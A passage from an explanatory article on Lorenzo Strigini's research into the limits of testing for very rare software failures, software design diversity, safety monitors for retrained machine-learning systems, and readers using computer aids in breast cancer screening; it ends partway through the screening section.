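# Lorenzo Strigini's research on diversity, human-machine systems and autonomous vehicle safety

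## Strigini's career and the limits of testing for very rare failures

Lorenzo Strigini is a systems engineer who studies how confident people can justifiably be in a critical computer system, given the evidence about it. He took his degree in electronic engineering at the University of Pisa in 1980 and worked at an institute of the Italian National Research Council in Pisa from 1984 to 1995. From 1985 to 1987 he was also a visiting scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he worked on multiple-version software, in which several separately written programs do the same task. In 1995 he joined the Centre for Software Reliability at what is now City St George's, University of London, and he directed it from 2012 to 2024. Nearly all his research is joint work. His main co-author on the limits of testing is Bev Littlewood, who founded the Centre.

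Failures of systems such as flight controls and the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor can kill people. Regulators often set numerical safety targets for these systems. Strigini's work is mostly about how to know whether a system meets its target, rather than how to build one that does.

### Why a program has a failure rate at all

A failure occurs when a system does not do what its users require. A fault is the design flaw that causes the failure when certain inputs arrive. Software does not wear out, and a program that has failed on an input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Each failure is therefore fully determined, but Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that it still makes sense to speak of the probability that a program fails, because nobody knows exactly which inputs will arrive next or which of them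 will trigger a remaining fault.

For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-down system, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. For a system that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour. Both numbers depend on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use, so the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Test results apply to real use only if the test inputs follow this profile.

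There are two ways to state how far test results support a claim. In classical statistics, 95% confidence in a claim means that, if the claim were false, results this good would turn up at most 5% of the time. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor assigns probabilities before seeing the results (the prior) and uses the results to update them (the posterior).

The classical calculation is short. If a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, and the outcome of one demand does not affect the next, it survives $n$ demands with probability $(1-p)^n$. A worse system would have a smaller chance still. So a tester who sees $n$ demands and no failures can claim a failure probability below $p$ with confidence $c$ once

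$$(1-p)^n \le 1-c.$$

For small $p$, this is about $n = -\ln(1-c)/p$, which is $3/p$ at 95% confidence and $4.6/p$ at 99%. Demonstrating a target of one failure in 1,000 demands at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible for many projects.

The same rule holds for hours. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in $10^9$ hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

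### The 1993 argument

Civil aviation does set that target, usually requiring fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for the most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether anyone could show that a system relying on complex software meets this requirement. They also cited a processor for urban trains with a requirement of $10^{-12}$ per hour. They took such requirements seriously, since in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour still leaves about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They used the term "ultra-high" dependability for required failure rates so low that no feasible amount of testing could by itself demonstrate them.

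They examined the kinds of evidence an engineer might offer and worked out how much each could show. The most mature was reliability growth modelling. Testers run the program, fix each fault that causes a failure, and fit a statistical model to the lengthening gaps between failures. These models can predict well, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In the test data of one command and control system, the program had run for 6,380 time units by the 40th failure, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

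Testers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A better model would not help, because there is too little information.

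Fixes add a further difficulty, since a bad fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. For a safety-critical system the cautious course is to count only the failure-free running since the last change. What does $t$ hours of such running tell an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge? Suppose the system fails at an unknown constant rate $\lambda$, and the assessor treats all values of $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. After $t$ clean hours the posterior density of $\lambda$ is $t e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging the chance of surviving $x$ more hours over that posterior gives

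$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

When $x = t$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has about an even chance of running for $t$ more. After ten thousand hours without failure, its chance of running for another billion is close to zero.

A strong prior would support the claim, but then nearly all the support would come from the prior rather than the testing. Suppose the assessor's existing knowledge is equivalent to $b$ hours of earlier failure-free running, so that the formula becomes $(b+t)/(b+t+x)$. For even odds of surviving another $10^9$ hours after a year of testing, $b$ must itself be just short of $10^9$, which means the assessor must have believed the conclusion before the test began.

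That leaves evidence from outside the failure record, and there were problems with each kind:

- *Structure.* Engineers calculate the reliability of redundant hardware from the reliability of its parts, and can do so because parts mostly break for separate physical reasons. Identical copies of a program share all its faults. Differently written programs may share some, and estimating how often they fail together at these levels takes about as much testing as the claim itself.
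- *Good engineering practice.* Standards prescribe careful methods, and careful methods probably help. But hardly anyone had data linking a given set of methods to a given failure rate.
- *Earlier products.* Software often does something new, which weakens the comparison with its predecessors. It also lacks the continuity of a steel beam: success on one input says little about a neighbouring one.

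Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim than any one part of it, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that even the combination was not enough. They concluded that nobody yet had a way to show that a system built on complex software meets an ultra-high dependability requirement. Building the system in hardware instead would not solve the problem, because design faults would be just as hard to find in a hardware design of the same complexity.

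Littlewood and Strigini returned to the paper eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its basic message still valid but some of the details out of date. Cheap computing had made very long simulated test runs possible. The weak points in such tests are the test equipment's fidelity in simulating real use and its ability to detect wrong outputs. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England had needed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ on demand, and the requirement in a newer British reactor proposal was $10^{-9}$.

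They also corrected writers who had credited them with a fixed limit, often $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand, beyond which nobody can assure software. They had given no such limit, and thought it absurd to expect one to hold for both a few lines of reactor protection code and an air traffic control network. When a requirement is too strict to assure, they saw three honest options: deploying the system with limited confidence, not deploying it, or openly setting a looser requirement and defending that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

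### What belief in fault-freeness adds

In the retrospective, they said that if they were rewriting the 1993 paper, they would put more weight on confidence, particularly belief in fault-freeness, which means that a system contains no design fault that could cause the failure in question. Reviews, proofs and strict coding rules all aim at having no faults, so they are better evidence for fault-freeness than for a particular failure rate. It is hard to see how they could be evidence for a rate of $10^{-9}$ as opposed to $10^{-8}$.

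Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observed that engineers rarely bring the two kinds of reasoning together, and the mathematics for doing so is simple. Let $P_0$ be the probability that the software has no such fault, and $q$ its probability of failure on demand if it does have one. Fault-free software survives any number of demands. Faulty software survives $n$ of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. So

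$$P(\text{survive } n \text{ demands}) \ge P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^n.$$

The formula uses "at least" because the assessor will not know $q$ exactly. If $q$ is an average over the possible values, or an upper limit, the true chance of survival is no lower than the formula gives.

The effect on long-run predictions is very large. If $P_0 = 0.9$ and $q = 10^{-3}$, the average probability of failure on the next demand is $10^{-4}$. An assessor who treats that average as the system's actual failure probability will predict that failure is practically certain within a million demands, but the formula gives at least a 90% chance of no failure in those demands.

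Testing now does more work too. Suppose the software has passed $n$ demands and must survive $n$ more. Writing $x$ for $(1-q)^n$, the chance is

$$\frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)x^2}{P_0 + (1-P_0)x}.$$

With $P_0 = 0.9$ this never drops below about 97%, whatever $q$ may be. An assessor with no prior knowledge would give even odds.

All of this depends on $P_0$, and the 0.9 here is only an example. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to check the theory that compliance with standards gives confidence in fault-freeness, which in turn supports a cautious prediction of failure-free operation. The theory explains how compliance with a good standard could support a very strong claim, but it does not provide a value for $P_0$.

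### Doubt about the safety argument itself

Any argument that a system is extremely safe may contain a mistake, such as an overlooked hazard or a false assumption, and more analysis of the same kind can repeat it. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case in which an elaborate approval process accepted a claim that operation then disproved. They argue that risk assessment should routinely include the chance of such an error. Such errors can occur even when analysts are honest. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told other dependability researchers that even the best people's best analysis cannot give 100% confidence.

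The formula is in a short forerunner of that paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose the safety argument claims a probability of accident per demand of at most $q_L$, and the assessor thinks this claim has probability $p_L$ of being true. If it is false, the assessor is still sure that the probability is no worse than some much higher $q_H$. Then the probability of an accident on the next demand is at most

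$$p_L\, q_L + (1-p_L)\, q_H.$$

With a claim of $10^{-9}$, 99% confidence in it, and $q_H = 10^{-3}$, the result is about $10^{-5}$, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so proving an even smaller $q_L$ would make no meaningful difference in early operation. In Strigini's version for airline passengers, if 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per flight and the other 10% have one as high as $10^{-2}$, a passenger on a new type accepts a risk of up to about $10^{-3}$.

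Safe operation lowers the bound, at a rate that follows from mathematics Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2011 in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. After $n$ demands without an accident, a very high failure probability is no longer believable, because it would have caused an accident by then, and a very low one adds little to the risk. The worst remaining case is a failure probability of around $1/n$, so the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of accident-free demands. It approaches $q_L$ but never reaches it. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a claim of $10^{-5}$ needs about 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the bound down to even $10^{-4}$.

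A fallback claim helps at the start, before operating experience can. Suppose the airliner's makers can show that, even if the claimed probability of $10^{-7}$ is wrong, the true one is no higher than $10^{-4}$. The passenger's bound then falls from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. Regulators already like to see evidence of this kind, which would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. They also tend to let new systems into service in small numbers and watch them closely, and the 2025 paper gives that practice a firmer basis.

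The 90% and 99% figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how often accepted safety claims turn out to be false, or how badly. Bishop and his co-authors call for that research, and Strigini has announced an analysis of airworthiness directives, the orders by which aviation regulators correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service. Until such data exist, the formula is much better for identifying which quantity dominates early risk than for estimating how large that risk is.

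### The dispute with Daniels and Tudor

Some practising engineers reject the whole statistical approach. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that software defects differ in kind from random hardware failures and that the usual models make unwarranted assumptions about them. The classical bound above models executions as a Bernoulli process. Daniels and Tudor accept that each execution either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is constant, as this model assumes.

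Most programs keep a memory of earlier runs. If a program counts its own executions in a 16-bit counter, and the counter wraps round to zero after 65,535 and causes a wrong output, the program will work 65,535 times and then fail with certainty. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor add that it is very hard to identify everything in its surroundings that a program depends on, that defects cluster in a few components, and that a hidden mode may lie dormant for years. They also say that running a million copies for one hour each gives no assurance about the second hour. They accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory, but believe it creates false confidence elsewhere.

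Their alternative is careful development, with mathematical proof of programs wherever feasible. They cite the record of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, the guidance under which regulators accept software for airliners. They know of no aircraft destroyed in passenger service because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly, after nearly 30 years and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service. In the accidents where software played a part, including the two 737 MAX crashes, the program did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. They conclude that the situation is less bad than the 1993 paper suggested.

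Littlewood and Strigini (2022) replied that May in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. They sort the objections into misuse of a model, validity of a model and adequacy of evidence. The leap-day program is an example of misuse, because an assessor who wants to predict behaviour over all dates must sample all dates, and failing to do so is "a textbook mistake". On validity, they agree that the Bernoulli model does not fit every system, but it does fit a reactor protection system, where demands may come a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next. More general models exist for other cases, and guidelines they wrote for the European Space Agency in 1997 explain how to handle programs with memory. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, makes the related point that the examples never met the model's conditions.

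The two sides agree about the adequacy of evidence more than the tone suggests. Both hold that testing cannot establish $10^{-9}$ in advance. But many safety-critical systems have much lower reliability requirements. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B had to achieve only $10^{-3}$ per demand, because other protection stood behind it, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated that with high confidence. Rejecting the method because it cannot establish $10^{-9}$ would rule it out for systems where it works.

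The reply is strongest on the aviation record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that thirty good years are statistical evidence, which Daniels and Tudor offer without the statistics. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the record is extraordinarily impressive and that some systems may well have achieved ultra-high reliability. But knowing this after massive use is different from knowing it before a new type enters service. To predict a new system's reliability from the record, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems developed under the guidance reached $10^{-9}$, and that following the guidance was the reason. They could then state a probability that the next system will reach it too, which is the kind of statement they set out to avoid.

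The letter does not specifically address the objections about clustered defects, hidden modes or the million copies running for an hour. It also does not address the claim that unsafe requirements are now the weak link. That claim matters for testing as well, since a test that checks outputs against an unsafe requirement will pass unsafe outputs that meet it. Calling the leap-day case a textbook mistake answers that objection only for dependencies the assessor has thought of. Leap years are well known, but sampling inputs in proportion to real use is harder when nobody has noticed that some feature of the environment matters.

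## Software diversity: how far a second, different program helps

If testing cannot show that one program is reliable enough, a designer can use a second program as a backup. An identical copy adds little because it has the same design faults and fails on the same inputs.

Running copies of the same program gives some protection against failure when the copies' circumstances differ. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that one family of fault-tolerant computers, made by Tandem, ran two copies of the software on loosely coupled machines and tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of the faults caused a failure only in a particular internal state, and the two machines did not reach that state in the same way.

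Design diversity means using two or more differently designed components for one task, so that one may work where another fails. In the simplest arrangement, called 1-out-of-2, either of two channels can shut down a reactor, and the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which engineers call a common failure. A 2-out-of-3 system runs three versions and takes the majority answer. One of the components can also be a person who checks a computer's advice.

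### The case for several versions

Algirdas Avizienis and his group at the University of California, Los Angeles, began developing the method in 1975 and named it N-version programming. Strigini's *List of publications* includes a 1985 paper with that group on DEDIX, a testbed for running multiple-version software. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes the method's "fundamental conjecture" that independent programming efforts will make identical faults much less likely in two or more versions.

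Strigini's rules aim to keep the development teams independent. The common specification should state what the program must do but not how, since a hint about method steers every team the same way. Teams may not talk to each other. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which keeps the messages so that it can later trace any "fault leak" between teams. The project can also require teams to use different programming languages, algorithms, tools, training or testing methods, and can even start from two separately written specifications.

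Diversity appeals to assessors because it could support a strong reliability claim with far less testing. If two versions each fail on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one demand in a million. Showing one in a million directly would take a thousand times as many failure-free tests as showing one in 1,000 for a single version. Avizienis also suggested in 1984 that combining versions that had skipped the usual verification might both cut costs and raise reliability. Both benefits depend on how often the versions fail together.

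### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of cases so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

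They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

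The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. This oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, often from different universities.

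Diversity still helped a good deal. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report that, on average, a single version failed on about 7 cases in 10,000, and a 2-out-of-3 system built from these versions failed on about 0.4 in 10,000, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Reliability also varied widely around these averages, and some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

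Avizienis and several former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment for using "classroom programmers", for not prescribing a development process, and for an acceptance test of only 200 cases. They also cited their own later experiment, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults cannot test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Nobody had published failure rates for that later experiment. In the earlier experiments from the same laboratory that did report rates, the programs were much less reliable than those in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Failures were also not independent in a NASA project with 20 versions from four universities, which used a method close to the one the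 critics favoured.

The reply is convincing on independence, but it does not settle whether a stricter process would reduce common failures. Knight and Leveson said that answering this would need a controlled comparison, which nobody had run. Their experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they cautioned that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

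### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already offered an explanation. It treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for the task. The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. If $X$ is a demand drawn at random from the operational profile, a randomly chosen program fails with probability $E[\theta(X)]$, the mean difficulty.

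Two teams that work in complete isolation correspond to two independent draws. On a particular input $x$, both programs therefore fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the assessor has to average over the inputs:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

The squared mean is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. So unless difficulty is constant, which is very unlikely for a real task, separately developed versions fail together more often on average than they would if they failed independently. When one version fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to have failed on it too.

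Suppose that 1% of demands each defeat a version with probability 0.1, and that the rest never do. One version then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Independence would predict a common failure once in a million demands, but the model gives $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or once in 10,000. That is 100 times worse than the prediction and still ten times better than one version. The outcome depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is:

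| Share of demands that cause trouble | Chance that a version fails on each of them | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, every programmer makes the same mistakes, so a second version does not help. The three cases could not be distinguished by testing a single version, because its failure rate is the same in all of them.

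Majority voting among three versions reduces failures less than a 1-out-of-2 system does. The vote fails on an input of difficulty $\theta$ with probability $3\theta^2(1-\theta) + \theta^3$. In the example with 1% of hard demands, a 2-out-of-3 system therefore fails about once in 3,600 demands, compared with once in 10,000 for the 1-out-of-2 system. Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. At a difficulty of 0.6, one version fails 60% of the time and the majority of three about 65%.

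The model is also relevant to the dispute over the students' programs. Even though it assumes that the teams are perfectly isolated, their versions do not fail independently. Stricter rules to stop faults spreading between teams may remove some shared mistakes, but they cannot make the versions fail independently while some inputs remain harder than others.

### Using different methods on purpose

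Avizienis had also recommended making the teams work differently, and here the theory is kinder to him. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)].$$

The covariance is negative when the demands that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the worked example, if each method has trouble with a different 1% of demands, the two versions never fail together. If half of the hard demands are the same for both methods, the versions fail together once in 20,000 demands, half as often as when both are developed with the same method.

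In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues say that no current application could justify assuming a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller had found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the case was rather contrived, and the data from the 27 student programs gave a positive covariance. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the crude rule that more difference is always better. If method B produces much worse programs than method A, a pair made with A and B can fail more often than a pair made with A alone. One can also construct cases where mixing methods makes a 2-out-of-3 system worse.

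Kizito Salako and Strigini later examined when diversity in development reduces common failures. They argued that complete separation between teams need not be the best policy. Expected reliability may improve if managers deliberately create a negative dependence between the developments, so that a mistake in one version makes the same mistake less likely in the other. A manager might achieve this by telling one team's testers where the other team had gone wrong, though this would break the isolation rules.

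To choose methods well, developers need to know which demands each method makes hard to handle correctly, and they seldom do. They may know which mistakes a programming language makes likely, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini studied such "forced" diversity in 2012 using a large population of programs, which no single industrial project can supply.

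### What an assessor can claim for a particular pair

Averages over all possible programs help with an early design decision, but a regulator has to judge the two programs actually installed, which may be much better or worse than average. The difficulty function does not help with this judgement, because estimating it would require many more versions than any real project produces.

The 2001 review offers a partial way round this. Testers can divide demands into classes $S_i$, such as the operating modes of a plant, and estimate how often each version fails in each class. In practice, similar demands usually pose similar problems for both teams, so their failures within a class will probably be positively correlated. Then

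$$P(\text{both fail}) \ge \sum_i P(A \text{ fails} \mid S_i)\,P(B \text{ fails} \mid S_i)\,P(S_i).$$

The sum limits what the developer may claim. A developer who multiplies the two overall failure rates and gets one in a million has to withdraw that claim if the sum comes to one in 10,000. But the sum cannot show that the system is as good as one in 10,000, since failures within the classes may be strongly correlated. To show that, the assessor still has to test the whole system, and diversity does not shorten the test. At the highest reliability levels, even testing the whole system fails. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at those levels.

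An average can also understate the benefit of a second version. The review gives a hypothetical case in which adding one only halves the mean failure probability, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the upper limit that 99% of systems would meet improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This could happen if good versions share a few persistent faults while bad versions have extra faults that affect different demands. The second version then mainly protects against the first being unusually bad. The difference matters to a developer who must satisfy a regulator about one particular system.

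### Two versions or one better one

A second version costs money that could go into improving the first. The total cost does not simply double, because each version needs its own coding but the requirements need writing only once (though with more care), and testers can run the versions side by side and look for disagreements. But the project also has more people to coordinate and a more complicated system to design. Testing has diminishing returns, which favours writing a second version. In one 1985 experiment with industrial programmers, a backup version masked about 70% of the primary version's failures. Reducing a single program's failures by that much might have cost more than writing the backup.

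In 1997 Les Hatton argued that several ordinary versions would beat one state-of-the-art version, and that the advantage would grow as the reliability target rose. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini tested this in their 2000 paper using data from two experiments. With the 27 student programs, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst versions one at a time. The advantage of a 2-out-of-3 system over a single version fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose with large swings to 92-fold after fifteen removals, which broadly supports Hatton's argument.

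The other data, from a set of 20 versions run in six environments with different simulated sensor failures, showed the opposite trend. In one environment, a single version failed on about 6 inputs in 1,000, and a 2-out-of-3 system was 64 times better. In the environment where single versions were most reliable, it was only about twice as good. Littlewood and colleagues conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They concluded, rightly it seems, that dependence between versions can grow or shrink as the versions improve, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen. In *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (2001) still wrote that "we badly lack knowledge" about how much diversity improves reliability in practice.

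The objection about cost is weaker where the different versions already exist. Gashi, Popov and Strigini studied this case in 2004 and 2007 using off-the-shelf SQL database servers, which store and retrieve records for other software. A user who combines two competing products does not have to pay for writing either. Language models may now be weakening the objection for custom programs too. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that they have made programs much cheaper to create, and that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. How often the versions fail together is a separate question from what they cost.

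Adding more versions of a program will not correct an unsafe requirement, because every version will implement it. Daniels and Tudor saw requirements as the weak point in modern aviation software. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not depend on it.

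By 2001, no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults had been reported in the diverse systems then in use, which included railway signalling and the Airbus aircraft. That is weak evidence for diversity, because careful development of single versions might have done as well. There is better evidence that the research has influenced engineers. *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, which City, University of London submitted to the British government's 2021 assessment of research, cites a letter from Radiy, a Ukrainian supplier of nuclear control systems with more than 70 installations. In the letter, senior executives credited the Centre's modelling with influencing their decision to adopt design diversity in products based on programmable chips. The university had an interest in presenting its influence favourably, and the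 letter includes no measure of any gain in reliability.

### When the main system learns

A safety monitor is a separate subsystem that monitors the main one and intervenes when it detects danger. It is also a diverse component, though simpler and with a narrower job. Its value depends on how often it misses the situations where the main system goes wrong. Littlewood and Miller's formula also applies, with the main system as A and the monitor as B.

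Engineers now retrain machine-learning systems repeatedly while leaving the safety monitor unchanged. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) examines the consequences. Retraining changes which of the main system's failures reach the monitor, so improving the main system can make the monitor less effective.

As an invented example, suppose the main system makes 100 dangerous errors over some period and the monitor catches 90 of them, leaving 10 accidents. Retraining then removes 80 errors, all of a kind that the monitor used to catch. The monitor catches 10 of the remaining 20, so its success rate has dropped from 90% to 50% although the monitor itself is unchanged, and there are still 10 accidents. If the retraining also introduces five new errors that the monitor misses, the main system makes 25 errors instead of 100, but accidents rise from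 10 to 15.

A monitor's success rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the main system, and a rate measured before the main system is retrained may be wrong afterwards. This weakens any safety argument that multiplies a new main system's error rate by the monitor's old miss rate, including one that a car maker might use to justify confidence before road testing. In the example with the five new errors, that calculation would predict 2.5 accidents instead of 15.

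## People working with computers: cancer screening and safety drivers

Two separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for both. A person and a computer that share a task can fail together for the same reason, but the computer's output may also change the person's decision.

Strigini studied such pairs with Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi of the Centre for Software Reliability and Peter Ayton of the university's psychology department. Their main case was breast cancer screening, in which a specialist known as a reader examines a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. Some readers also had a computer aid that marked possible signs of cancer. Its makers intended the marks only to stop readers overlooking something, and readers still had to judge what each marked feature was.

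### A model of the reader and the computer

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models the reader and the aid as two components of one system. Its worked example is missed cancers, but the same equations also describe needless recalls.

Their first model described the intended procedure, in which the reader searches the films alone, then looks at the computer's marks, and finally judges every feature that either of them found. The search is then a 1-out-of-2 system, so Littlewood and Miller's formula for two different programs applies to it. But readers may not search and judge in separate steps, in which case nobody can measure separate error rates for searching and judging. They may also judge a feature differently depending on whether the computer marked it. Strigini and colleagues therefore looked for a model with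 weaker assumptions.

Their second model makes no assumption about how the reader works. For each class $x$ of cancers, let $m(x)$ be the probability that the computer fails to mark the cancer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the reader misses it when the computer has succeeded, and $f(x)$ the probability that the reader misses it when the computer has failed. The difference $t(x) = f(x) - s(x)$ measures how closely the reader's success goes with the computer's. The reader misses a cancer of class $x$ with probability $s(x) + m(x)\,t(x)$, and averaging over the cancers that occur in practice gives

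$$P(\text{miss}) = E[s(X)] + E[m(X)]\,E[t(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}[m(X), t(X)].$$

The covariance is positive if the computer tends to fail on the cancers where its failure makes most difference to the reader. Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with invented but realistic figures:

| Class of cancer | Share in practice | Computer fails to mark it | Reader misses it if the computer succeeds | Reader misses it if the computer fails |
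|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Multiplying the averages and ignoring the covariance would give about 17.5%. Cutting the computer's failures tenfold on the difficult cancers alone would lower the overall miss rate to 17.1%. The same improvement on the easy cancers alone would lower it only to 18.7%, even though they are nine times as common, because readers find most of them without the computer's help. Even a perfect computer would leave the rate at 16.6% unless the readers also changed.

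The model also helps analysts apply trial results to real screening. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so trials include far more cancers than a reader would normally see, and they may include a different mix of easy and difficult ones. An analyst can correct for the mix by changing the shares in the table. It is harder to correct for changes in the readers, who may become more complacent as they get used to the aid, or better at spotting its failures.

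$t(x)$ can be large even if the computer influences no one. Suppose one class contains both obvious and faint cancers. The computer and the reader will both tend to miss the faint ones, so readers will do worse on the unmarked cancers in that class even if they never look at the marks. To separate influence from shared difficulty, researchers have to show readers the same cancers with and without the computer's output.

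### What happened when the computer missed a cancer

The opportunity came from a British trial of an aid called R2 ImageChecker, in which 50 readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the aid and once without it, at least a week apart. The aid did not significantly change the readers' average sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). But the aid had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond to a miss.

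In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The computer had missed 20 of the cancers, marking either only the wrong places or nothing. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the set with the computer's marks, and nobody told them that the aid would do much worse than before.

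They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with the aid in the earlier trial. The new cancers might have been harder to detect, so Alberdi and colleagues ran a second study in which 19 other readers examined the same cases without the aid. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Cancers in the set | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
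|---|---|---|
| 10 that the computer marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 that it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |

Both explanations were partly right. The unaided readers also did badly on the cancers that the computer had missed, which is the shared difficulty in the model. But the aided readers did much worse, which suggests that the computer's output influenced them. The gap on correctly marked cancers was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gaps were not. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, and from their assessments Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the aided readers still did worse, recalling 61% compared with 73% for the unaided readers.

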